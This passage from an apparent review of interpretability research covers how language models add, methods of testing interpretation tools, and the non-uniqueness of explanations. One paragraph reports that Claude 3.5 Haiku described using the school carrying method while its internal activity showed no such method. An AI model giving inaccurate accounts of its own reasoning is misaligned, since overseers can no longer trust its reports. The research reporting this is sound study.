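As in modular addition, each pair gives the number's position on a circle, and increasing the number by T makes one full turn. Stretching a circle along a line makes a helix, and here four circles share one line. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, we add 3.6 turns and 5.9 turns to get 9.5 turns, which ends at the position for a last digit of 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn make 0.95, the position for 95. The line helps distinguish 95 from 195, which has the same position on every circle.

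To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a number's real activation with its helix approximation. At the best layer, the approximation had 86% of the real activation's effect on the correct answer's score, compared with 73% for the same number of principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. They also found that about 1% of the neurons were enough to solve 80% of the problems. Replacing the inputs to those neurons with formulas made of waves preserved about 75% of the performance.

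Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that language models add using the Clock method from modular addition. They show that GPT-J's middle layers receive helices representing the numbers a and b and produce one for a + b, but they could not isolate how the layers compute it. Accounts of small modular-addition networks disagree about how this step works. The helix did worse than the principal components on multiplication and two other tasks, so the models' representations of numbers contain structure beyond the helix.

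### Parallel paths and a misleading explanation

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. For 36 + 59, one path estimated that the sum was near 92. In a parallel path, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" promoted answers ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

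When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method, including the carried 1. Its internal activity on this longer prompt contained the same kinds of features as before and no sign of that method. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its way of adding came from a separate part of what training rewarded.

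The last-digit feature was also active in text that did not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of a journal, it helped predict the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This change is good evidence that the model uses the feature, but they do not estimate what share of the model's additions the two paths explain. Their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

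A third way to divide the work is by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) found separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds, even in models that treat a three-digit number as one token. In one example, they replaced the activations of the units neurons during 347 + 231 = 578 with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and the answer changed to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the predicted answer in 51% of sums for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in the 70B model, between 15% and 33.5%. When the new units digit should have produced a carry, the tens digit usually stayed the same, so the model probably handles carries elsewhere.

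### Whether the accounts conflict

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier research into algorithmic and heuristic explanations, but much of the evidence is compatible with both. A neuron that uses the circle with period 2 can respond to even results, and one that uses the circle with period 100 can respond to a range of results. Nikankin and colleagues would call these neurons heuristics, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe them as waves. In a small sample of neurons, Baeumel and colleagues found that rules about even numbers tended to belong to the units group and rules about ranges to the hundreds group. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku also resemble a 2024 result by Zhou and colleagues. According to *Close enough?* (2026), their models used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and fast ones to work out remainders.

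The accounts differ on whether one procedure turns a and b into a + b or many independent rules each promote certain answers. Ablations by Nikankin and colleagues show that the rule neurons contribute to the answers, but those neurons could be parts of a more regular procedure. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock method may be one of several methods used together, especially in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for a + b had less effect.

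Neither percentage shows whether the network follows the school method. The 96% shows that the researchers found the relevant parts, but it would be just as high if those parts used that method. The 75% comes from testing formulas for what the neurons receive, not for how the network combines a and b.

### Carrying in longer sums

A language model writes its answer from left to right, whereas the school method works from right to left. For each digit, the model therefore has to work out whether a carry will arrive from columns it has not yet written. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied this in Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, using sums of three ten-digit numbers. They propose that the model estimates a continuous quantity:

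Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. The whole-number part of Φ is the carry. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so Φ for the hundreds column is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1.

The model's activations shifted smoothly with Φ, and its errors were most common where Φ was close to a whole number, because there a small error in the estimate of Φ changes the carry and puts the digit off by one. Most of this evidence comes from probes and maps of the activations. It shows that the model contains a continuous signal related to the carry, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses this signal to calculate the carry.

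Errors in larger models fit the same pattern. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked several models to add two numbers with up to 100 digits and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, except in a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code, which made far fewer errors. Most errors were of two kinds. The model either lined the numbers up wrongly or made a carrying mistake, in which it carried from a column that added up to 9 or failed to carry from one that added up to 10. Together these explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% of those by GPT-5 and 92.4% of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The carrying mistakes occur next to the threshold, since a total of 9 corresponds to a Φ between 0.9 and 1, and a total of 10 to a Φ between 1 and 1.1.

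The carrying errors seemed to occur independently of one another. If a model has a 2% chance of failing at each column that requires a carry, it will get a sum with 20 such columns right about 67% of the time. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold up to three digits. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

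Small networks trained only on arithmetic can come closer to the school method. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer that learned multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, its activations represented the carry into the next digit. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes a fully verified transformer that adds multi-digit whole numbers. The researchers then placed it inside a larger network, which reused much of the addition circuitry when trained to subtract as well. Transformers can therefore learn to carry explicitly, and whether they do depends partly on the training data and the format of the numbers.

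### Two networks that draw the same skull

A language model and a school method differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference matters. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two small networks with the same output. Each network takes in a pixel's position and distance from the centre, and outputs its colour. Running the network on every pixel draws a picture, in this case a skull. Each neuron's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so the researchers could see what every neuron contributes.

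The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose pictures they liked and a program produced mutated versions of the networks that generated them. Networks started small and gained neurons and connections over many generations, and nobody had set a skull as the target. The researchers trained the second network by gradient descent to reproduce the finished skull image.

They then changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved network, a single weight could control a recognisable part of the skull, for example by opening and closing its mouth. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that did not correspond to its parts or preserve its symmetry.

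The two networks can respond so differently because there are many ways to draw the same picture. A neuron that computes e^(−x²), where x is the horizontal position, has the same activation at x = −2 and x = 2. Anything the network builds on that neuron alone is symmetrical and stays so when a later weight changes. Another network could draw the same picture with separate neurons for the left and right halves, but changing a weight that affected only one half would break the symmetry.

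Kumar and colleagues call the disorder in the trained network a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network uses several disconnected mechanisms for what could be one concept, and entangled because mechanisms for unrelated things interfere with one another. They hypothesise that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce such representations. If large models also have these representations, they could be worse at generalising, creating new things and continuing to learn.

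A network that draws one picture may be a poor guide to a model trained on a vast range of text. Kumar and colleagues reply that the picture shows the network's output for every possible input, so it is a small-scale analogue of everything a language model can produce. The analogy is incomplete, though, because gradient descent had only one skull to reproduce, so nothing in its training favoured a mouth that could open. Training on many faces, with their mouths open and closed, might well favour one.

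The experiment also changed several things at once. Picbreeder's visitors chose among variants at every step, which may have favoured networks whose mutations produced interesting changes. The networks also grew as they evolved, while the trained network had a fixed structure. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the trained network's disorder to gradient descent alone, and expect evolution towards a single fixed goal to produce something similar.

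Evidence from other networks is mixed. The last-digit feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to be one mechanism reused for sums, tables and citations. In Llama 3 8B, however, addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of their 100 most selective neurons for each digit position. In 2026, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on five hidden processes by ordinary gradient descent, yet the transformers represented those processes separately. None of these studies changed single weights to see whether related behaviour changed in an orderly way, which would test the hypothesis more directly.

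### Starting from a known algorithm

An engineer can also write an algorithm as a neural network, with each step as a layer, and then train it. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, point out that the algorithm may then explain the architecture but not the trained network, because training can move the weights to values with no clear relation to the original algorithm. They call an interpretation generic if it fits the architecture whatever the weights are, and specific if it depends on the actual weights.

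Their example is a network that classifies textures. They treat each texture as a random pattern whose statistics are the same everywhere, so that one image is enough to estimate them. The algorithm, known as the scattering transform, works as follows:

1. Compare the image with a small wave pattern at every position, which measures detail of one size and direction.
2. Take the absolute value of each result.
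3. Repeat both steps on the results, using further wave patterns.
4. Average the results over a large area.

Without the second step, the average would lose most of the detail. For example, results of 1, −1, 1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

The network's initial weights, Θ₀, carry out this algorithm exactly. Training then adapts them to real textures while limiting how far they move:

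‖Θ − Θ₀‖ ≤ R

Here Θ stands for the weights after training, and R is the largest distance allowed. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under a stability condition, there is an upper limit on how much worse the network can do on new images than on its training images. This limit is proportional to R/√M, where M is the number of training images. If R doubled, keeping the same limit would require four times as many training images.

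The trained weights can be compared with the original algorithm, but even if they stay close to it, some steps may no longer mean the same thing. Zhang and colleagues say only that the trained network roughly retains the interpretation. The approach also requires an algorithm that is already close to a good solution. It suits textures because researchers already have useful statistics for them. A language model trained from random weights has no original algorithm for comparison, so researchers have to test any algorithm they attribute to it against its particular weights.

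### Whether trained models converge

If the data largely determine what a network learns, separately trained networks should end up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are becoming more alike. As vision and language models get larger, they measure the distance between examples in increasingly similar ways. For instance, two pictures close together in a vision model tend to have captions close together in a language model. Huh and colleagues suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

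The evidence depends on how researchers measure similarity. A local measure finds the ten nearest neighbours of each example in both models and counts how many they share. A global measure, such as centred kernel alignment, compares the similarities of all pairs of examples. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher scores by chance. The score that unrelated representations get on global measures rises with the number of neurons per layer. On the local measure, it stays at about 1% with 1,024 examples, however many neurons the networks have. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks can score higher by chance because they have more pairs to choose from.

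To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then recalculated the best score many times. They took the level that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed, τ, as the new zero:

corrected score = (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

Here s is the original score. If s is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the corrected score is about 0.17.

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between centred kernel alignment and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more able, their representations increasingly matched those of the vision models in which examples are neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours are.

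Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that correcting the best score over many layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but reports no consensus on what the models are converging to. There is good evidence that models agree on which items are neighbours, but this does not show that they are approaching reality itself. They may agree partly because they learned from similar data with similar objectives.

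Models can also share a pattern without being equally able to use it. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number representations of every language model they examined. The same waves appeared in simple counts of how often each number occurs in text, presumably because people favour round numbers. The researchers then trained several kinds of network on the same text and tested whether a linear probe could recover a number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored at chance, even though its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

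A wave with period 10 means that the average representation differs between numbers with different last digits. If the representations of numbers with the same last digit vary much more than these averages do, the groups overlap and the probe fails. Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies. The transformer still learned the waves, but the probe did no better than chance. Waves alone are poor evidence that a model adds with angles, so the case for the helix depends on the patching experiments.

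### Proposed differences and their exceptions

Each general difference that these comparisons suggest between learned and engineered solutions has at least one counterexample.

| Learned solutions tend to… | Strongest evidence | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| have less separable parts | Changing single weights in the trained skull network of Kumar and colleagues distorted the picture without respecting its parts | The verified addition circuits in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* also served subtraction |
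| be more redundant | In the experiments of Nikankin and colleagues, much of the accuracy survived the removal of any one rule | In a network trained on modular addition, removing any one of five frequencies greatly increased the loss |
| rely more on the physical medium | Thompson's tone circuit did not work in simulation or when rebuilt from separate chips | A table of 128 bits fully specifies each evolved majority rule, whatever hardware runs it |
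| handle a narrower range of inputs | Models tested by Bie and colleagues lost accuracy on longer numbers, while the school method works at any length | The learned Game of Life circuit is correct on every possible grid |
| lack explicit intermediate results | Wen and colleagues found a continuous signal for the carry instead of a whole number | The multiplication network in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* represents the carry into each digit |

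## Tests of interpretation methods on systems with known workings

Researchers can check how often an interpretation method goes wrong by testing it on systems whose workings they already know. They cannot check this directly when they study how a large language model adds, because nobody knows for certain how it does so. The test systems include engineered systems such as microprocessors, networks into which researchers have built a particular algorithm, and networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A method that misses a known mechanism, or reports a learned one where none exists, deserves less trust elsewhere. Success is weaker evidence, because the test system may be easier to interpret than a large trained network.

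### A microprocessor studied like a brain

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied popular neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. Jonas and Kording used a simulation based on this wiring to run the first ten seconds of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, with nobody playing. They treated the games as three behaviours of an animal.

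Engineers have a good explanation of how this chip works. The processor reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by adding two numbers held in small stores called registers. The adding circuit is made of one-bit adders, each adder is made of logic gates, and each gate is made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether their methods would lead towards this explanation.

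They began with lesions, fixing one transistor at a time in the "on" state and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. Of these lesions, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two, and 186 stopped only one. Those 186 transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as adders, which only one game happened to need during its first moments. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from the results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

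Jonas and Kording next used tuning curves, which neuroscientists use to show how a neuron's firing rate depends on a property of a stimulus. They counted how often each transistor switched on and compared this with the brightness of the most recently drawn pixel. A small number of transistors switched on much more often at certain levels of brightness. They displayed five of these, none of which is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The pattern probably arose because both the transistors' activity and the picture changed from one stage of the game to the next.

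They also measured correlations among 64 transistors during Space Invaders. Most pairs were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that assumed the transistors act independently failed badly at predicting how many would switch on together. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern, and neuroscientists often take it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the chip, the pattern comes from ordinary logic and does not reveal the adders or instructions.

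Other analyses found both true and false connections. One method infers that a region influences another if the first region's past activity helps predict the second's future activity. It correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator (the register that holds results), but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns, some of which matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them explains little about how the chip processes information.

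Jonas and Kording accept that a chip differs from a brain, but they point out that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. The chip is deterministic, has only one type of transistor and allows any experiment. Neurons are noisy, work in parallel on a huge scale and typically have several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor.

Lesions can reveal more in a trained network than in the chip. The chip uses the same wiring for every game, and only the program in memory differs between Donkey Kong and Pitfall, so no transistor could be specific to a game. A trained network stores what it has learned about a task in its weights. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off the neurons for one arithmetic rule in a language model, accuracy fell most on the problems that the rule covers. Researchers can also give a network inputs that isolate a single operation. Jonas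 and Kording expect that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated one calculation, and that knowing about adders would have let them search for one. Their results are strong evidence against inferring a part's role from a lesion or a tuning curve alone, but much weaker evidence against experiments that test a specific hypothesis.

### Algorithms planted in networks

In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do. For example, a program can check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once by counting, for each position, how many positions hold the same number. It answers "yes" only if every count is 1. An attention head can make the comparisons and a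 later layer can check the counts. Because the compiler assigns these steps to specific parts of the transformer, researchers can check whether an interpretation method finds those parts.

Compiled weights are a less realistic test because they are much tidier than trained ones, with separate directions in the activations for each variable and most weights set to zero. InterpBench, a set of test networks that Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, reduces this problem by training each network to follow a chosen program internally. Replacing the activations that represent one of the program's variables with those from another input should change the output as it would in the program, and replacing any other activations should change nothing. The resulting weights look more like those of ordinary networks, but the location of each variable is still known.

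Researchers can also plant features instead of whole algorithms. Sparse autoencoders, which apply sparse coding to the activations of language models, rebuild each list of activations from a few learned directions. Researchers hope that each direction matches a feature the network uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested this on artificial activations made by adding up known features. They used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the features, with about 20 active at a time, and gave the autoencoders the correct total and active number of features.

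When all the features were equally common, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but found almost none of the features. One of the three closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features. In a more realistic test, where some features were much more common than others, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others between 7% and 9%, mainly the most common ones. An autoencoder can therefore rebuild activations fairly well from directions that don't match the true features, because 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions can be combined in many ways to approximate the same activations.

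### Describing functions from the outside

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of over 2,000 functions with known descriptions, built to test language models that act as interpreters. Some functions are formulas, some rearrange text, and others imitate parts of a neural network, such as a neuron that responds to words about road transport. Many have deliberate complications. For example, one function gives the capital of any country except those in South America. The interpreter chooses inputs, receives the outputs and writes a description of the function.

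GPT-4, the best interpreter at the time, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often started with common words such as "apple" and "car", which reveal little about a neuron that responds only to spiders. On functions that respond to one or two concepts, starting it with a few relevant examples raised its score from 0.56 to 0.89. These results are out of date because they come from 2023 models, which are far weaker than current ones.

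For the functions in the FIND benchmark that rearrange text, GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.82 when a judge used them to pick the right example out of three. Its code for those functions scored only 0.23, because the code had to reproduce the outputs exactly. A vague description can evidently pass the easier test. FIND also tests only descriptions of what a function does, so an interpreter could get a perfect score without finding out how any function works.

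### A puzzle network and its unplanned bug

The trading firm Jane Street designed a network by hand as a public puzzle and released all its weights. The network output 0 for almost any text input. A university student named Alex, whose solution the firm later described, noticed that every weight was a whole number, so the network could not have come from ordinary training.

He worked out the end of the network first. The last two layers compare 16 numbers v with 16 stored numbers x, using this formula for each pair, where R is the common neuron rule that turns negative numbers into zero:

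R(v − x − 1) − 2R(v − x) + R(v − x + 1)

For whole numbers, this equals 1 if v and x are the same and 0 otherwise. If v is 7 and x is 7, the three terms are 0, 0 and 1. If v is 8 and x is still 7, they are 0, −2 and 2, which add up to 0. A bias of −15 then makes the network output 1 only if all 16 pairs match. Alex still had to find out how the roughly 2,500 earlier layers turned text into the 16 numbers.

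Tracing circuits by hand failed, so he used a computer to search for an input that would produce a 1. He reduced the problem from about two million nodes to 75,000 by merging neurons that only passed a value along, but the search still did not finish. A different kind of solver reduced its version of the problem from 200,000 variables to 20,000, then made no further progress.

A plot of the layers' widths showed the same pattern repeated 32 times, which led Alex to guess that the network computed a hash function, which turns text into a number in a way that is very hard to reverse. He fed text into the network and compared the output with that of several common hash functions, and MD5 matched. The stored numbers were therefore the MD5 hash of the answer, which the puzzle's designers had hinted was two English words. A list of the 10,000 most common words was too short, but a longer list produced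 the solution.

Alex also found that the network gave the wrong hash for text longer than 32 characters. He matched its neurons to the variables of MD5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which stored the length of the text incorrectly. For a length of 384 bits, for example, the first two bytes should have been 128 and 1, but the network stored 384 and 0. He suspected that the error was a clue, but the designers had not known about it. The planted answer was therefore slightly wrong as a description of the network.

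This is a single success, and it depended on the network using a well-known algorithm. Once Alex had the right hypothesis, he could test it easily and use it to explain individual neurons, much as Jonas and Kording suggest for adders. Someone studying a language model may have no known algorithm to look up.

### Whether planted answers are too easy

Planted mechanisms may be tidier than learned ones, with fewer redundant paths and less interference between features. Such simplifications can greatly affect results. The TopK autoencoder's success fell from 99.9% to 43% when some features were made rarer than others. Even those features were artificially simple, because they occurred independently of one another, while features of real text often occur together. A high score on planted answers is therefore not a reliable estimate of accuracy on real networks.

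Failures are more informative than successes, provided the test resembles the intended use. If an autoencoder can't find the features in data that fit its assumptions exactly, there is little reason to expect it to do better on data that fit them only roughly. Small networks that learned a task by gradient descent would be a more natural test, but their workings are less certain. For instance, researchers have revised their accounts of how networks do modular addition, and those revisions would have changed which answer counted as correct.

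### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard software identified activity in parts of the salmon's brain as related to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. If someone tests 1,000 regions that contain only noise and accepts any result with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance, about 50 regions will pass.

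*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results in AI research. One demonstration used BERT, a language model, with random weights. Many of its activation patterns correlated with whether a film review was positive or negative, and a probe could classify the reviews better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss as a statistical accident, because even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can still distinguish a review that contains "awful" from one that contains "superb".

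Sparse autoencoders can give results on random networks that are as plausible as those on trained ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with randomised weights. A language model described the text that activated each of a sample of learned directions, and a separate run used the description to predict where the direction would be active. In many cases, the descriptions predicted activity about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. The predictions were only at chance level in a control where the same word received a new random representation each time it occurred. So the descriptions depended on words having consistent representations, which a random network also provides.

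The trained and random networks differed in some ways. In random networks, a direction tended to respond to one or a few particular words at every depth, while in trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represent more abstract features. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks better when the models were small. Heap and colleagues add that an autoencoder might be describing a random network correctly, since the network performs a simple kind of computation when it preserves the structure of its input. A high score is still not evidence that the network learned anything.

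Korznikov and colleagues ran the opposite control, keeping a trained language model, Gemma 2 2B, and randomising part of the autoencoder. When they held the learned directions close to random starting points, the autoencoder's descriptions scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. It also did about as well at changing one fact in the model's output without disturbing others. But the directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, so each could turn by up to 37 degrees, which allowed a good deal of learning. When they fixed the directions completely, the score for changing facts fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62, and in another type of autoencoder the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Learning therefore affects these measures, but a good score alone doesn't show how much learning there was. On a test of how well a single direction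 identifies a concept such as the topic of a news story, completely fixed directions matched trained ones at 0.70, perhaps because one of the more than 70,000 directions fitted the concept by luck.

The baseline for a claim about learning should therefore be a random network with the same architecture, analysed in the same way. Suppose a method gives a trained network a score of t. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on N random copies and calculates:

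p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least t) / (N + 1)

If 19 random networks all score lower than the trained one, p is 1/20, or 5%. A probe with 75% accuracy would pass if the random networks reached about 60%, but not if several of them reached 76%. The size of the gap also matters, because a statistically reliable gap can be so small that training contributed little.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other, narrower baselines, such as randomising a single block of layers to see whether a result depends on it, or using copies of the network from partway through training. AI researchers can run such tests easily, whereas neuroscientists cannot make an untrained copy of a brain. The tests also help to make claims falsifiable, one of the standards that Barez and colleagues say recent work has called for. But doing better than a random network shows only that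 a result depends on training, and several explanations of the trained network may still fit equally well.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for every explanation of networks small enough to search thoroughly. One of them had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR. They tried two common strategies:

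- Find a circuit, meaning a part of the network that does the task alone, and then interpret its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits that made no errors, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.
- Start with an algorithm and look for neurons that behave like its variables when somebody swaps their activations. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches between them, with at least one for each.

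A simpler network shows how this can happen. Let R be the same rule as in the puzzle network, and let the inputs be a and b:

first pair: R(a + b) − 2R(a + b − 1)

second pair: R(a − b) + R(b − a)

Both expressions equal XOR. The first uses the rule "at least one input is 1, but not both", and the second uses "a without b, or b without a". Suppose a network contains all four neurons, adds the two results and answers 1 if the total is above 0.5. The total is 2 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. Either pair of neurons would give the right answers alone, so a search for circuits finds two different algorithms. Individual neurons can also be ambiguous. R(a + b) takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it looks like OR with a threshold between 0 and 1, and like AND with a threshold between 1 and 2. How other neurons use its output rules out some of these readings, but more than one may remain.

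Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons wide, the median number of explanations found by the first strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Training on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

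These counts overstate the problem in some ways. Two explanations count as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves little behaviour to explain. Many of the circuits would also fail a stricter test. In the four-neuron example, if the network used only the first pair of neurons, disabling that pair would break it. The network would in fact keep working because the second pair also does the task, so a full explanation has to include both pairs. Méloux and colleagues recommend criteria of this kind, which require a causal reason for leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest circuit is enough, since a circuit with one more neuron could still be the right one.

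They also consider whether explanations need to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which assume different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. If two explanations of a network agree about every intervention anyone might carry out, choosing between them may make no practical difference. But researchers test only some interventions, and explanations that agree on those may disagree on others. For the resistor networks, physicists could count the blind directions and identify which measurement would remove them, but no comparable calculation exists for explanations of a large neural network.

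### Matching any algorithm to any network

Searching for an algorithm's variables becomes even less conclusive if the search can combine activations in complicated ways. The method is a form of patching with three steps:

1. Run the network on two inputs and convert the activations of a layer into new coordinates, using an invertible map φ.
2. Replace the coordinates that stand for one of the algorithm's variables in the first run with those from the second.
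3. Convert back to activations, finish the run, and check whether the output is what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

If the outputs always match, researchers say that the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any invertible map, such a match exists for any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets these conditions:

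- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third conditions allow the map to carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces a distinct activation, the map can in effect identify the input from its activation and calculate the algorithm's variables from it. After a replacement, it can select an activation that leads to the required output. A match therefore reveals nothing about how the network performs the task. The conditions are plausible for many networks but not guaranteed. Some language models, for instance, may be unable to produce certain outputs.

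Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps in practice. Each test sentence named two people and then had one give something to the other, and the model had to supply the missing name. The algorithm's single variable was the order of the names. A complicated map matched the algorithm almost perfectly to Pythia models of every size with random weights, and less accurately to small trained models that could not do the task. The theorem does not cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

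Hilary Putnam made a related argument about physical objects in 1988. A rock passes through a series of distinct physical states, so we can pair these states with the successive states of any automaton and say that the rock implements it. A common reply is that a real implementation must also behave correctly in situations that did not occur. This reply is not enough by itself for networks, because replacing activations already tests some of those situations.

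The most direct remedy is to restrict the map. With a linear map, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's own accuracy on the names task, as we would expect if the map detected something the model had learned. But researchers have evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss those. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be. They also note that even a linear map sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the model got the answer right, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

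Testing on new cases also helps. The complicated map failed on sentences with names absent from its training data, because it had learned a rule for particular names rather than for the order of any two names. Overfitting would be much less likely to produce a match that holds for new names, new sentences and different trained copies of a network. Compact proofs avoid the problem differently, because their guarantee of accuracy holds even if other explanations fit equally well.

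### Counting explanations as the same

Explanations that look different may be equivalent. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They use this principle to compare two networks without first describing what either does. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks can't be distinguished this way, and a score near 0 means they always can.

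They tried this on six transformers that they had coded by hand to recognise lists containing each number from 1 to 10 once. Four sorted the list first and two counted duplicates. Using the training technique behind InterpBench, they made 100 variants of each, with different architectures and weights. Pairs of networks that shared a program got high scores. Pairs with different sorting programs averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting program averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected how similar two programs were, as well as whether they matched exactly.

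On the task with two names, pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families had average scores of 0.73 and 0.92, while pairs across the families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although two cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high. If a small model and a large one share an interpretation, researchers could study the small one and apply the result to both.

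The approach would merge explanations that differ only in wording, but it would still treat sorting and counting as different, so it can't make every explanation unique. Making the variants also requires knowing which parts of a network are irrelevant. For the models with two names, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so a mistake in those circuits could carry over into the comparison.

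## Surveys of neurons and features in language models

The tests with known answers mostly used small networks or parts that somebody had planted. A large language model can have more than a million neurons, and researchers interpreting one must first choose which parts to describe. They can describe individual neurons or directions, which are patterns of activation across many neurons that a second trained system picks out. Many researchers turned to directions from about 2023, but several studies in 2026 argued for going back to neurons.

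In a transformer, the neurons belong to blocks called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, usually one per layer. An MLP takes in the residual stream at one position, calculates an activation for each of its neurons and adds the results to the stream. In many current models, each neuron calculates two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and combines them:

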